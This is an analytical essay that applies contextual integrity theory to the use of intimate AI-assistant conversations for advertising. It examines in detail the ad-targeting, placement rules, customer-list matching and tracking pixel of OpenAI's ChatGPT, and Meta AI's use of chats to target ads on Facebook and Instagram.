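# Contextual integrity and limits on advertising drawn from intimate conversations with AI assistants

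## Contextual integrity and the steps from a chat to an advertisement

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write emails and look things up, and also to discuss troubles they might otherwise take to a friend, a doctor or a bank. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 47% reported talking to ChatGPT about health and wellness, 35% about personal finances and 13% about legal matters. Some 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

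Some companies that run AI assistants now use people's conversations with them to choose advertisements. Users typed the words freely, and the company that uses them is often the one that received them. According to contextual integrity, a theory developed by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, people keep their privacy when information about them flows by the norms of the context in which they shared it. If privacy instead meant secrecy, users would give it up by sending a message, and if it meant control over their information, clicking "I agree" might settle the matter. Applying contextual integrity to advertising means working out which inferences about a person should be off-limits, whether consent can permit them, and how developers could build a limit into the models.

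### Contexts, norms and flows

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wrote about public surveillance, such as closed-circuit cameras and shopper cards, which people resent even though it often collects nothing secret. Her explanation built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life has separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice. Each setting also has norms about information, and Nissenbaum named two kinds. Norms of appropriateness cover what is fitting to reveal. For example, it is fitting for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition, but not about a salary (Zimmer, 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards.

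Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* (excerpted online by Internet2, a networking consortium of US universities) made these ideas more precise. It defines a context as a structured social setting with its own activities, roles, relationships, power structures, norms and purposes. In health care, for example, the purposes include curing disease and relieving pain. An informational norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Transmission principles include confidentiality, need, entitlement, legal compulsion, notice, consent and sale. Consent is therefore one of several transmission principles and has no special power to make a flow acceptable. Nissenbaum differs here from most American privacy practice, which relies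 almost entirely on notice and consent.

Anyone who leaves out a parameter can miss what has changed. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the example of a video camera in a public place. People there could look back at a passer-by who saw them, but they cannot look back at whoever watches the recording. The camera therefore removes the old transmission principle, reciprocity. Its defenders overlook this change when they argue that the people filmed have lost nothing because any passer-by could see them.

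### One message and five recipients

In an invented example, someone types late at night, "I haven't slept since my husband left. Can I keep the house on one salary, and what do I tell our ten-year-old?" The message's parameters vary with the recipient.

| Recipient | Sender | Subjects | Information types | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | The writer | The writer, the husband, the child | Sleep, the separation, money, the child; all of it fits | Confidence between friends, who expect to hear such things from each other |
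| A doctor | The writer | The same three people | Sleep and distress fit; the mortgage is mostly beside the point | Professional confidentiality; specialists may learn what they need |
| A bank | The writer | The same three people | Salary, loan and household fit; the sleepless nights do not | Need: what the bank requires for a decision on the loan, under financial privacy rules |
| An assistant | The writer | The same three people | All of it, in the writer's own words | Unsettled; the writer wants an answer, and the company's terms may permit storage and other uses |
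| The assistant's advertising system | The company that runs the assistant | The same three people | Labels worked out from the words, such as "separated", "mortgage", "trouble sleeping", "parent" | Commercial exchange; advertisers pay to reach people with such labels |

A doctor or a bank would ordinarily hear only part of this, while the friend and the assistant hear all of it. People tell an assistant this much partly because it converses with them. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue that users disclose more in recurring, relationship-like exchanges with a chatbot than in a single use of a tool, because they come to trust it, and that the system can store and analyse what they say indefinitely. The information is also about the husband and the child, who have not agreed to any use of it, even if the writer has.

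The assistant's row combines two recipients. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. Participants judged the same disclosure by opposite norms, depending on whether they were thinking of a nonjudgmental conversation partner or a company that holds data. Memory, meaning what an assistant stores from one conversation and can use in later ones, also changed the transmission principle, because a remark made for one task became a lasting fact available for every task. Participants were relieved not to have to repeat themselves, but they also found the information appearing in conversations where it did not belong. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that "telling the assistant" can refer to two flows at once.

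Everything about the flow changes between the assistant and the advertising system except the subjects. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that the internet conglomerates of the time should partition the information they held along the boundaries of contexts, whoever owned the servers. She therefore rejected the reasoning a company may offer here, that nothing has flowed because the words never left its servers. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, take a similar line in a study of AI companies that report users to the police. They treat an automated scan inside the company as a separate flow because it has a new purpose, and they compare each later stage with the original conversation instead of with the stage just before it. The same comparison is useful for advertising. Sorting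 a message by topic, matching the topic to an advertiser, showing the advertisement and recording the purchase each look like a small step from the last, but the purchase record is far removed from the original question about a ten-year-old.

### The test for a new flow

Nissenbaum's procedure, in the book passages on Internet2, has nine steps that fall into two stages. First, the analyst describes the new practice as a flow, identifies the context, and looks for departures from its settled norms. A departure in any parameter is a prima facie violation, which creates a presumption against the practice. The analyst then weighs harms, threats to autonomy, and effects on power and fairness, and finally considers how the practice affects the context's own purposes. A good enough result can overcome the presumption. For example, doctors break patient confidentiality when they make required reports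 of certain diseases to public health officials. Nissenbaum accepts this because it supports the values of health care itself, and explicitly not because of a general trade-off between patients' interests and other people's. That justification would not cover a doctor who sold the same records to a marketing company.

In a later version, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, the first stage has three possible outcomes: the flow conforms to the norms, breaches one, or falls into a lacuna, where no norm covers it. A breach and a lacuna both lead to the second stage. Using the late-night message to an assistant for advertising is a breach if the norms of medicine and banking cover the message, and a lacuna if no norms do. Either way, the company has to justify the use, and it can't do so just by pointing out that no rule exists yet.

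The second stage would find both harms and benefits. A seller of expensive loans could reach a frightened person on the night they are most likely to borrow. But advertising can also pay for assistants that some users could not otherwise afford, and the writer might be glad to hear of a family mediator. In a 2011 essay, Nissenbaum considers a politician's website that invites citizens to talk back, and argues that people who expect their recorded views to be sold to third parties will be more wary and less frank. If a user holds back from an assistant in the same way, for example about their salary, they get worse advice about the house.

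That last argument is partly a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. The users Tran and colleagues surveyed doubted on average that their conversations would stay private, but nearly half discussed their health anyway. So distrust does not always stop people from disclosing sensitive information. But a one-off survey cannot measure how much more they would have disclosed if they had trusted the company.

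### The commercial uses of a chat

"Using chats for advertising" covers at least five practices, and a limit on one may leave the others alone.

Current-chat targeting means choosing an advertisement based on the conversation in progress. For example, the writer asks about keeping the house, and an offer to refinance the mortgage appears under the answer. The industry calls this "contextual" advertising, a term unrelated to contextual integrity. Although it needs no stored file on the user, it is more intrusive here than it was beside a newspaper article, because the advertisement is matched to a person's account of a collapsing marriage.

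Profile targeting draws on past chats, memory or other records of the user. With this kind of targeting, the refinancing offer could appear a week later, beside a question about pasta, even if the writer never asked the assistant to remember anything. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. In that analysis, the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory.

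A company can also use the chat to pick advertisements on another platform, such as in a social media feed or before a video, where other people may see them. For example, a ten-year-old using the family tablet could see an advertisement for divorce lawyers before either parent has decided what to tell the child.

Customer-list matching starts with the advertiser's own data. A lender, for example, uploads its customers' email addresses or phone numbers, usually in scrambled form, and the platform finds the matching accounts. The lender can then show ads to those people, exclude them, or ask to reach others who resemble them. This doesn't require chats, but a platform that holds them could combine them with the list and let the lender target customers who have recently asked whether they can manage on one salary.

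In the last step, measurement, the advertiser reports purchases to the platform, which works out which advertisements led to sales. The AI company then learns, for example, that the person who could not sleep has bought sleeping tablets. Information can also leak to the advertiser. Suppose a lender pays for an advertisement shown only to people labelled "separated". Anyone who clicks on it and gives their name reveals to the lender that they are probably separated, even though the AI company has not shared any of the conversation.

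### Placement rules and use rules

Limits on these practices are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. A placement rule determines which conversations may have an advertisement beside them. A use rule determines which facts or inferences may be used to choose an advertisement, wherever it appears.

A company could promise only that it will show no advertisements in conversations about mental health. The answer to the late-night message would then carry no advertisement, provided the company's software recognised the topic. But if the same person asked for a packed-lunch recipe the next morning, the company could show an advertisement for sleeping tablets without breaking its promise. A use rule alone, by contrast, would allow a randomly chosen advertisement for garden furniture to appear under the advice about the child. This would be tactless, but the system would not have used any fact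 about the writer to choose it.

In Nissenbaum's terms, a use rule restricts a flow of information. A placement rule mostly protects the purpose of a conversation by keeping advertisements out of it, and does not restrict where the information goes. The two rules largely coincide when targeting is based on the current chat, because the advertisement appears beside the words used to select it. They do not overlap at all when targeting is based on a profile or takes place on another platform, because the advertisement can then appear away from the conversation that informed it. A placement rule also creates sensitive information. To keep advertisements away from conversations about mental health, the company must examine every conversation and mark the ones that qualify, and only a use rule can govern what the company does with the mark.

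Rules on use are harder to write. In *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan lists the use of chatbot inferences for advertising among the open policy questions and adds that nobody has settled what data such a limit should cover. Besides the user's words and the model's answers, a chatbot application may keep condensed notes on past chats and logs of hidden intermediate steps. A rule about "inputs and outputs" could miss the notes or logs that contain the label "separated".

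### An assistant belongs to no settled context

The theory yields norms only once someone has identified the context, which is difficult when an assistant can act as a search engine, a confidant and a financial adviser within a single message. For the easier case of search engines, Nissenbaum proposed in a 2011 essay to borrow norms from the established setting with the most similar purpose. She argued that people search the web to learn things, much as they use a library catalogue, so search engines should follow librarians' norms of strict confidentiality and perhaps prompt deletion of records.

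*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, by the law professor Diamantis, objects that the company will propose its own analogue. Google would probably describe its users as consumers of a service, or as an audience for its advertisers, and Diamantis finds nothing in the theory that obliges a neutral judge to prefer the user's description. An analogy can also bring in unwanted norms. Diamantis had to show a driver's licence to get a library card, and wonders whether a search engine that is like a library could demand one too. *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (Prégent, 2025) criticizes the same use of analogy on the theory's own terms. On Nissenbaum's account, norms have authority because they developed within a particular context and serve its ends. They lose that authority when an analyst applies them to a different context.

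The library card is not much of a problem, because an analogy by purpose carries over the rules that serve the shared purpose, and libraries check identity mainly to get their books back. The dispute over who names the context is more serious, and the little evidence available suggests that users have not settled it. Tran and colleagues showed each respondent 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and varied seven features at random. If people had applied the norms of the clinic or the library to their chats, their responses should have depended on whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, and whether the purpose was research or personalised advertising. Neither had a significant effect, but consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details did. Perhaps norms specific to chats have not formed, or perhaps, as the researchers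 suggest, people dislike the sharing so much that the recipient hardly matters. Every scenario sent the conversations to a named outside recipient, so the result is only weak evidence about how people would judge a company that picks advertisements from its own chats.

Nissenbaum has a reply that neither critic fully answers. She argued in 2011 that the internet is not a context but a medium, which people use to bank, pray or consult a doctor. An assistant is plausibly a medium in the same sense, so only the context of the question needs to be identified. The late-night message then falls under health, finance and family life together. But medical confidentiality depends on people who are answerable for it, and, as Cheon and colleagues observe, AI companies have no professional duty of that kind. They propose a protective baseline under which a company may use a conversation to produce the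 reply but must justify any other use. They call this a normative choice and do not claim to have observed it among users, which seems honest.

### Whatever becomes normal

Relying on settled norms also creates a bias towards existing practice. Nissenbaum, in her book, calls the first stage of the test "inherently conservative" because it treats any departure from established practice as suspect, even a welcome one. The second stage is meant to correct this. But conservatism also protects bad practices that are already established. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, points to technologies that reinforce existing injustices without violating any entrenched norm, and so go unnoticed.

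From this, Diamantis predicts that a company that moves slowly enough will never depart noticeably from what people expect. It might begin with labelled advertisements beside shopping questions, then start using memory, and reach the message about the house some years later, when few users would find it strange. Diamantis argues that courts would make things worse because their mistakes would not cancel out. A firm wrongly forbidden a practice can alter a detail and try again, but when a judge wrongly permits one, people get used to it and their new expectations become the standard for the next case. Diamantis is discussing a hypothetical world in which courts adopt the theory as law, and concedes that every rival theory may do worse.

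In the glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, the procedure ends without any evaluation when a flow conforms to the relevant norms. If advertising from intimate chats came to count as normal, an analyst who followed the steps mechanically would stop before considering anyone's interests or purposes.

### How far purposes can carry the argument

Nissenbaum replies to both objections that the theory ultimately rests on the ends, purposes and values of a context, not on its norms. In her 2011 essay, she recommends handling cases without precedent by starting from these and working back to the norms that would serve them. She adds that people should reject entrenched norms that no longer promote those ends. By 2019 she was describing purposes as the essence of a context and regretting that she had not stressed them enough. Her definition from that year requires conformity with *legitimate*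 norms, and the mechanical reading of the procedure ignores that qualifier.

Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that how a service is funded does not determine which standards apply to it. Private hospitals and schools charge fees, and people still hold them to the standards of medicine and education. Her argument answers a common defence of advertising, that a service funded by advertisements is a commercial setting and should follow the market's norms. Google's founders once wrote that the goals of advertising do not always match those of good search.

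It also gives some protection against drift. The writer of the late-night message wants to sleep, keep a home and be kind to a child, and those aims will stay the same however used to advertisements people become. A company that sells the label "cannot afford the house" to lenders who profit when borrowers fail works against those aims, and would still do so in ten years.

A context's purposes give less guidance when the advertisement might be useful. Nissenbaum admits that purposes are often the most contested part of a context. A company can say that its assistant exists to connect people with the things they need, which is not absurd when the question is about a mortgage. Diamantis notes that even sharing search histories could pass the test if it really advanced the searcher's research, and complains that the theory does not rank values that conflict. Prégent quotes Nissenbaum conceding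 that the relevant norms are sometimes impossible to locate, and arguing that other theories of privacy do no better in such cases. Suppose the refinancing offer is fair, the system chose it from the current chat alone, and the company stored nothing. Two careful people could apply every step of the test and still disagree. One might approve because the offer helps to keep the house, while the other might object because someone in that state should not have to wonder who is selling to them.

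## ChatGPT: advertisements chosen from the conversation

OpenAI shows advertisements under ChatGPT's answers and chooses them mainly from the current conversation. Since the programme began, it has also let its advertising system use people's past chats. If OpenAI used only the current conversation and stored nothing, ChatGPT would be close to the hard case of the fair refinancing offer.

### From a US test to 89 countries

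OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 in the United States, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the company would match advertisements to the topic of the conversation, to past chats and to the user's earlier reactions to advertisements. It gave the example of someone looking up recipes, who might see an offer for meal kits. OpenAI also ruled out advertisements near subjects it considered sensitive or regulated, such as health, mental health and politics.

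In an update on 26 March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people were dismissing the advertisements. It did not say what the metrics were. The metrics covered about six weeks when the rules kept advertisements away from health altogether, so they do not measure how users reacted to the looser rules that followed.

OpenAI first loosened the rules on where advertisements could appear. According to Bask Health's *ChatGPT Ads*, a vendor's guide for telehealth companies, in April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations that ask for medical, legal or financial advice. The guide is a second-hand source with a commercial interest in the subject, but OpenAI's present rules are consistent with its account, since they exclude people in personal difficulty and contain no general ban on those three topics.

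OpenAI then let more kinds of businesses advertise. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported on 12 August that the company now allowed some health and finance advertisements and had changed its rules four times since March. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, the company may accept approved health and financial advertisers in the United States case by case, and licensed lawyers may also advertise there. Together the two changes make it possible for a hospital to advertise under a general question about hospital treatment, which the February rules did not allow.

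In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-service tool for buying advertisements. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October the advertising programme covered 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

This history only partly supports Diamantis's prediction that a company will move in steps too small for users to notice. OpenAI relaxed its placement rules in stages over a few months. But at the start it announced the use of past chats, arguably the larger departure from what people expect of a conversation.

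### How the system picks an advertisement

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* describes the steps in an engineering account of the system that OpenAI gave in October 2026. If someone asks for a pasta dish that a child will eat, the system turns the conversation into search queries, which might resemble "quick family dinners", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. An index then finds advertisements whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. The index is "approximate", meaning that it accepts a near-best match to save time.

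A language model that OpenAI fine-tuned for this job also interprets the chat and proposes candidate advertisements. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that the model interprets what the user wants over several turns. An early remark can therefore influence the advertisement under a much later answer.

The system then checks the candidate advertisements for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, manage budgets and remove duplicates. An auction, not the language model, determines placement and price. Just before display, the system can still suppress an advertisement it classes as inappropriate or one that arrives too late. A different model writes a neutral introduction to any remaining advertisement.

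OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the standard form of such an auction, each advertisement's score is its bid, b, multiplied by its relevance, r. The highest score wins, and the winner pays only as much as it needed to bid in order to beat the runner-up:

price = (b of the runner-up × r of the runner-up) ÷ r of the winner

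For example, a meal-kit company bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5, which gives a score of 2.0. A cookware shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.3 and scores 1.5. The meal-kit company wins despite its lower bid and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or $3 per click. If the parent has also mentioned getting home late every evening, and the system raises the meal kit's relevance to 0.75 as a result, the price falls to $2. The guide does not give OpenAI's exact formula, but in any auction of this type an advertiser can profit from a detail in a conversation it never sees.

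The models, services and code that handle advertising are separate from those that write the answers. So a fault in the advertising system does not delay a reply, and OpenAI says that advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers. This matters to a person asking whether they can keep their house. The separation keeps advertisements out of the answer, but the conversation still goes to the advertising system.

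### Personalization on and off

Users can switch off what OpenAI calls ads personalization. The user help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, which has the same title as OpenAI's guide for advertisers, explains which signals OpenAI still uses to choose ads when personalization is off.

| Signal | Personalization on | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
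| The advertisement's text, its landing page and the advertiser's description of suitable conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | Yes, unless the user turns off a second switch for these alone | No |
| Advertisements the user has seen, hidden or clicked, and stored topics of interest | Yes | No |

Turning the switch off therefore stops targeting based on a profile built from chats, but not targeting based on the current chat. Someone who turns it off because of one painful conversation keeps that conversation from influencing ads in later ones, but the advertising system can still use it to choose ads while it is happening.

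Memory can also affect ad selection through ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT remembers that a user lives alone with a child, it may mention this while suggesting a recipe, which makes the remembered fact part of the current conversation. The help page lists "personalized model responses" among the signals for users who have personalization on, but not in the shorter list that applies to everyone, which suggests that OpenAI has thought about the problem.

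Users can see and delete the topics that the system has stored for advertising, although removal from OpenAI's servers may take up to 30 days. Deleting these topics does not delete the chats. The help page lists no control that lets a user exclude one subject, such as a divorce, from the selection of advertisements while leaving the others in. Qualifying advertisers have finer control than users, because OpenAI lets them list "negative phrases" to keep their brand away from particular conversations.

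A user can avoid advertisements by opening a Temporary Chat, which also neither uses nor updates memory. But few people distressed about a husband leaving will think about which kind of chat to open before they start writing.

### Where an advertisement may appear

The OpenAI policies of 20 November keep advertisements out of conversations that might embarrass an advertiser, such as those about weapons or gambling, and out of "sensitive user contexts". Under that second heading, OpenAI gives three groups of examples:

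- Emotional dependence means an unhealthy reliance on ChatGPT, including exclusive attachment to it or its use in place of human support.
- Mental and personal health covers a sensitive condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and significant mental distress in a specific person.
- Personal vulnerability covers a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion, unstable housing, serious illness, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship.

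The system checks what a conversation is about, whether that subject is central, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily exclude a conversation, and presenting the subject as fiction or education does not automatically make the conversation eligible for advertising.

By these rules, the late-night message should have no advertisement under it. "I haven't slept since my husband left" discloses relationship distress, and the question about the house raises the possibility of losing a home. Both are central. The writer also asks for help with a frightened child, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable reading under which all this counts as a passing reference. (The software still has to recognise the situation, and it will sometimes fail.)

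Other cases are less clear. Suppose that a week later the writer opens a new chat and asks, "What do lenders want to see when one person takes over a joint mortgage? My husband moved out in March." The subject is now mortgages, the separation takes up one short sentence, and nothing in the wording expresses distress. The conversation could well be eligible for advertisements, and approved mortgage lenders are among the businesses that OpenAI may admit as advertisers in the United States. In another case, the writer stays in the original chat and asks for a lasagne recipe twenty messages later. OpenAI assesses conversations rather than single messages, which suggests that the chat would remain excluded, but it does not explain how long a disclosure stays central after the subject changes.

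There are good reasons for the passing-reference clause. If every mention of illness excluded a conversation, someone shopping for running shoes would exclude the chat by mentioning a sore knee, with little benefit to anyone's privacy. But people often write briefly and practically about serious things, especially when they want something done, so a short mention may show only that the person is composed.

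OpenAI has also moved from excluding topics to excluding personal situations. In February it excluded "health". The current help page excludes "personal health", and the detailed policy refers to a condition "involving a user, their family member, or a close friend". Contextual integrity partly supports this change, since a student's question about insulin and a patient's are different flows with different subjects. But users do not always identify themselves as the patient. Someone who has just noticed a tremor may ask only, "What are the early signs of Parkinson's disease?" The February rule would have covered that question whoever asked it, while the current rule depends on the user saying that the question is personal or on an inference that it is.

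### A painful chat and a later, ordinary one

The next morning's request for a packed-lunch recipe is harmless, so the placement rules allow an advertisement beside it. OpenAI says that if personalization and memory are on, ChatGPT "may save and use memories and reference recent chats when selecting an ...". Those recent chats would include the one from the previous night.

OpenAI does not state in its ad policies, its help pages for users and advertisers, or its launch announcement that it excludes past chats from ad selection if they were too sensitive to carry an advertisement themselves. It promises that advertisements will not appear "near" sensitive topics, but this still allows one beside a recipe. It also promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information about health or politics, but this does not limit what OpenAI's own system may consider. At launch it promised "guardrails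 to prevent narrow ads targeting", which seems to concern the size of an audience. Its ban on health advertisements that prey on distress applies to the product and how it is presented. A mattress company with an acceptable advertisement would break none of these rules by reaching someone because they had told ChatGPT that they could not sleep.

The rules on advertisers prevent some uses of the separation. Dating apps may not advertise on ChatGPT, so the label "separated" cannot trigger an ad for one. But a licensed family lawyer in the United States may advertise, and the lawyer's ad could appear under the packed-lunch recipe.

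None of this proves that OpenAI's system works this way. The company refers to "select signals" from a user's broader experience, and these may exclude chats that its placement software has marked as sensitive. Such a filter would be natural to build because the marks already exist. But OpenAI has not announced one, so it could remove any filter it has without notice. The system also might not avoid sensitive chats by default, because OpenAI lets advertisers pay for campaigns that aim for purchases instead of views. A system that learns from purchases could find that people who have chatted about insomnia tend to buy mattresses, and show them mattress ads without anyone at OpenAI deciding to target them.

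An outsider could test whether past chats affect which advertisements appear. They would open two groups of new accounts with the same settings, hold one conversation about a separation in each account of the first group, and then ask the same few hundred questions about recipes and travel from every account. If the first group saw more advertisements for lawyers and mattresses, the past chat would be the likely cause. It is feasible to collect enough data. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) mentions ChatGPT Ad Library, a site that puts consumer questions to ChatGPT and reports having recorded at least 43,410 advertisements in 415,289 placements. To test the effect of past chats, such a collection would need accounts whose histories differ in a known way.

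### Customer lists and the 404 Media test

Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, reported that the news site 404 Media bought two advertisements in ChatGPT in October 2026 to find out how the targeting worked. Both warned users that ChatGPT was not private and that OpenAI hired people to read chats, and linked to the site's earlier article about this. OpenAI's buying tool asked for "context hints", which are plain-language descriptions of the conversations where an advertisement would be relevant. 404 Media asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT chats or current technology. OpenAI uses such hints to guide its matching system, not as exact rules. Advertisers can also bring their own information about people.

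The same tool lets advertisers match customer lists. An advertiser, who Cox notes can be "essentially a random person", may upload email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers of Android phones. The email addresses and phone numbers can be in plain text or hashed, which means converted into codes. The same address or number always produces the same code, so OpenAI can compare them. Cox asked whether OpenAI hashes the plain-text lists on arrival, as Meta does, but the company did not answer that question.

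An advertiser needs a list of more than 25,000 entries to target the people on it with an advertisement. It can use a smaller list only to exclude people. OpenAI's spokesperson described a stricter rule, under which at least 25,000 people on the list must match ChatGPT users. The spokesperson added that OpenAI deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, that being on a list does not by itself cause an advertisement to appear, and that advertisers cannot see who matched. *Here's How ChatGPT Is Targeting You With Ads* (Dellinger, 2026) points out that this last limit prevents anyone from using the tool to look up a particular person's ChatGPT account.

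The minimum makes it hard to target one individual, but it does much less to protect people who are on a list because of something sensitive. If a chain of sleep clinics uploads 60,000 patients' addresses, the audience is large, but everyone in it has or had a sleep problem. The patients gave their addresses to arrange treatment, so sending those addresses to OpenAI is a secondary use with a new recipient, whatever OpenAI later does with the file. According to Bot Mutiny, Zach Edwards, co-founder of the advertising research company DecryptAds, told 404 Media that advertisers who share such data should have to register as data brokers and let people remove themselves.

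Turning off personalization may not prevent targeting based on customer lists. The setting's wording refers to past chats, activity and preferences, and OpenAI lists advertisers' "targeting selections" among the signals it does not tie to the setting. OpenAI does not say whether those selections include customer lists.

OpenAI's main defence of the programme is that advertisers never see chats, memories, names or email addresses, and receive only totals such as views and clicks. This is a substantial protection, because advertisers cannot leak or resell conversations they do not have. A click can still reveal something, since OpenAI allows fixed tracking codes in the web address an advertisement links to. A law firm could tell that its advertisement with hints about divorce had brought a visitor, but because the hints are loose, it would learn only that the visitor was probably asking about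 something related to divorce. The defence also does not cover OpenAI's own advertising system, which is a recipient too and receives the full conversation.

### What the measurement pixel sends back

OpenAI gives advertisers a "pixel", a piece of code that they add to their websites. OpenAI's developer documentation, *JavaScript Pixel*, describes it as a way to measure what people do on a site after they click an advertisement in ChatGPT. When someone clicks, OpenAI adds a reference code to the address of the advertiser's page. According to OpenAI's *Conversion measurement*, the pixel stores the reference code in a cookie and sends it back if the visitor later buys something.

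In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the independent researcher Buchodi (2026) found that the pixel also sends a second identifier. Buchodi traced this on a phone, using two separate methods to capture traffic. While a person uses ChatGPT, the software creates a random identifier, and OpenAI's server signs a short-lived token that ties the identifier to the person's account. The identifier is stored in an OpenAI cookie. When the person later opens a page that contains the pixel, the browser sends OpenAI this cookie along with data about the page, such as the article or product on it. Buchodi compared the result with several months of traffic that included 936 advertisers' pixels on 1,029 web hosts.

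Buchodi concludes that OpenAI can connect a person's activity on those sites to their ChatGPT account. The evidence for every step that takes place in the browser is strong. But Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI has observed the last step, in which its servers would match the cookie to the account. It would be odd for OpenAI to build a token that contains both the account and the identifier if it never meant to match them. Browser traffic cannot show whether OpenAI uses any match to choose advertisements or only to count sales.

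The data that advertisers send to OpenAI can be as intimate as anything in a chat. A hospital may be an approved advertiser. If it put the pixel on every page of its site, and a ChatGPT user read its page about erectile dysfunction, OpenAI would receive data about that page with an identifier tied to the user's account, even though the user had told ChatGPT nothing. Placement rules would not apply because there would be no conversation to assess. A promise that advertisers never see chats would not be relevant because the advertiser would be sending the data to OpenAI. OpenAI tells users that it chooses advertisements with "information that stays within ChatGPT". This may be accurate in the sense that chats do not leave, but customer lists and pixel data both come from outside.

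### The price of having no advertisements

Users can avoid advertisements by paying for the Plus or Pro plan. Those on the free plan can also turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI does not offer this option on the Go plan, so Go subscribers who want no advertisements have to upgrade to Plus or Pro, or return to the free plan and turn them off there.

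The free option without advertisements makes consent to them more meaningful than it would be if refusing meant losing the assistant. But refusing is easiest for people who use ChatGPT least. Someone who writes to it through a sleepless night, repeatedly going over the mortgage and the child, may well reach the option's lower usage limit. ChatGPT may then show a banner with two ways to continue: upgrade to a paid plan or turn the advertisements back on.

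## Meta AI: chats used for advertising without an opt-out, and whether consent counts

Meta uses people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, including ads. It puts no ads in the conversations themselves, so a placement rule like OpenAI's would do nothing for these users. Meta has a use rule, which lists seven topics that it says it does not use to show people ads. People who use Meta AI cannot opt out of having their chats about other topics used.

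### From the chat to the feed

Meta (2025) announced the policy on 1 October 2025, began notifying users on 7 October and put it into effect on 16 December. At the time, more than a billion people used Meta AI each month. The policy covers both typed and spoken conversations, including what people say to the assistant through the microphones in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, according to *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025). In Meta's example, a user who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta would not use conversations from before 16 December.

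The policy does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Elsewhere, users still had no setting to opt out a year later, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), a comparison of nine services dated 6 December 2026. Meta's announcement has a passage headed "You're in Control", but the tools it describes adjust which ads and posts appear and do not stop Meta from using the chats. WhatsApp is a partial exception. If someone keeps it out of Accounts Center, which links a person's accounts on Meta's different apps, their WhatsApp chats with Meta AI do not affect what they see on the other apps.

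Meta justifies the practice by saying it may learn from a chat that someone likes hiking, just as it would if they had posted a reel about hiking or liked a page about it. But people post reels for others to see, while they ask an assistant questions to get answers. The 300 ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than social media posts or emails, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. The difference between chats and posts hardly matters for hiking, but it matters more for the 26% who had used ChatGPT for mental health support and the 21% who had discussed personal relationships with it.

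### Seven topics

The excluded topics are religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. The list closely follows the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, although Meta does not apply the policy in the EU, among other places. Those categories cover facts that have often exposed people to persecution or discrimination, and were not designed to identify the troubles that make people easier to sell to.

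Meta's list omits debt, grief, loneliness, immigration status, divorce and unemployment. Someone could ask Meta AI how to tell a creditor that they cannot pay, what to do with a dead parent's flat, or which documents an employer may demand from a person whose visa has expired, and none of these questions clearly falls under the list's seven headings. Some might if Meta reads the headings broadly, since grief can become depression and immigration status is often linked to ethnic origin, but Meta does not explain how broadly it reads them.

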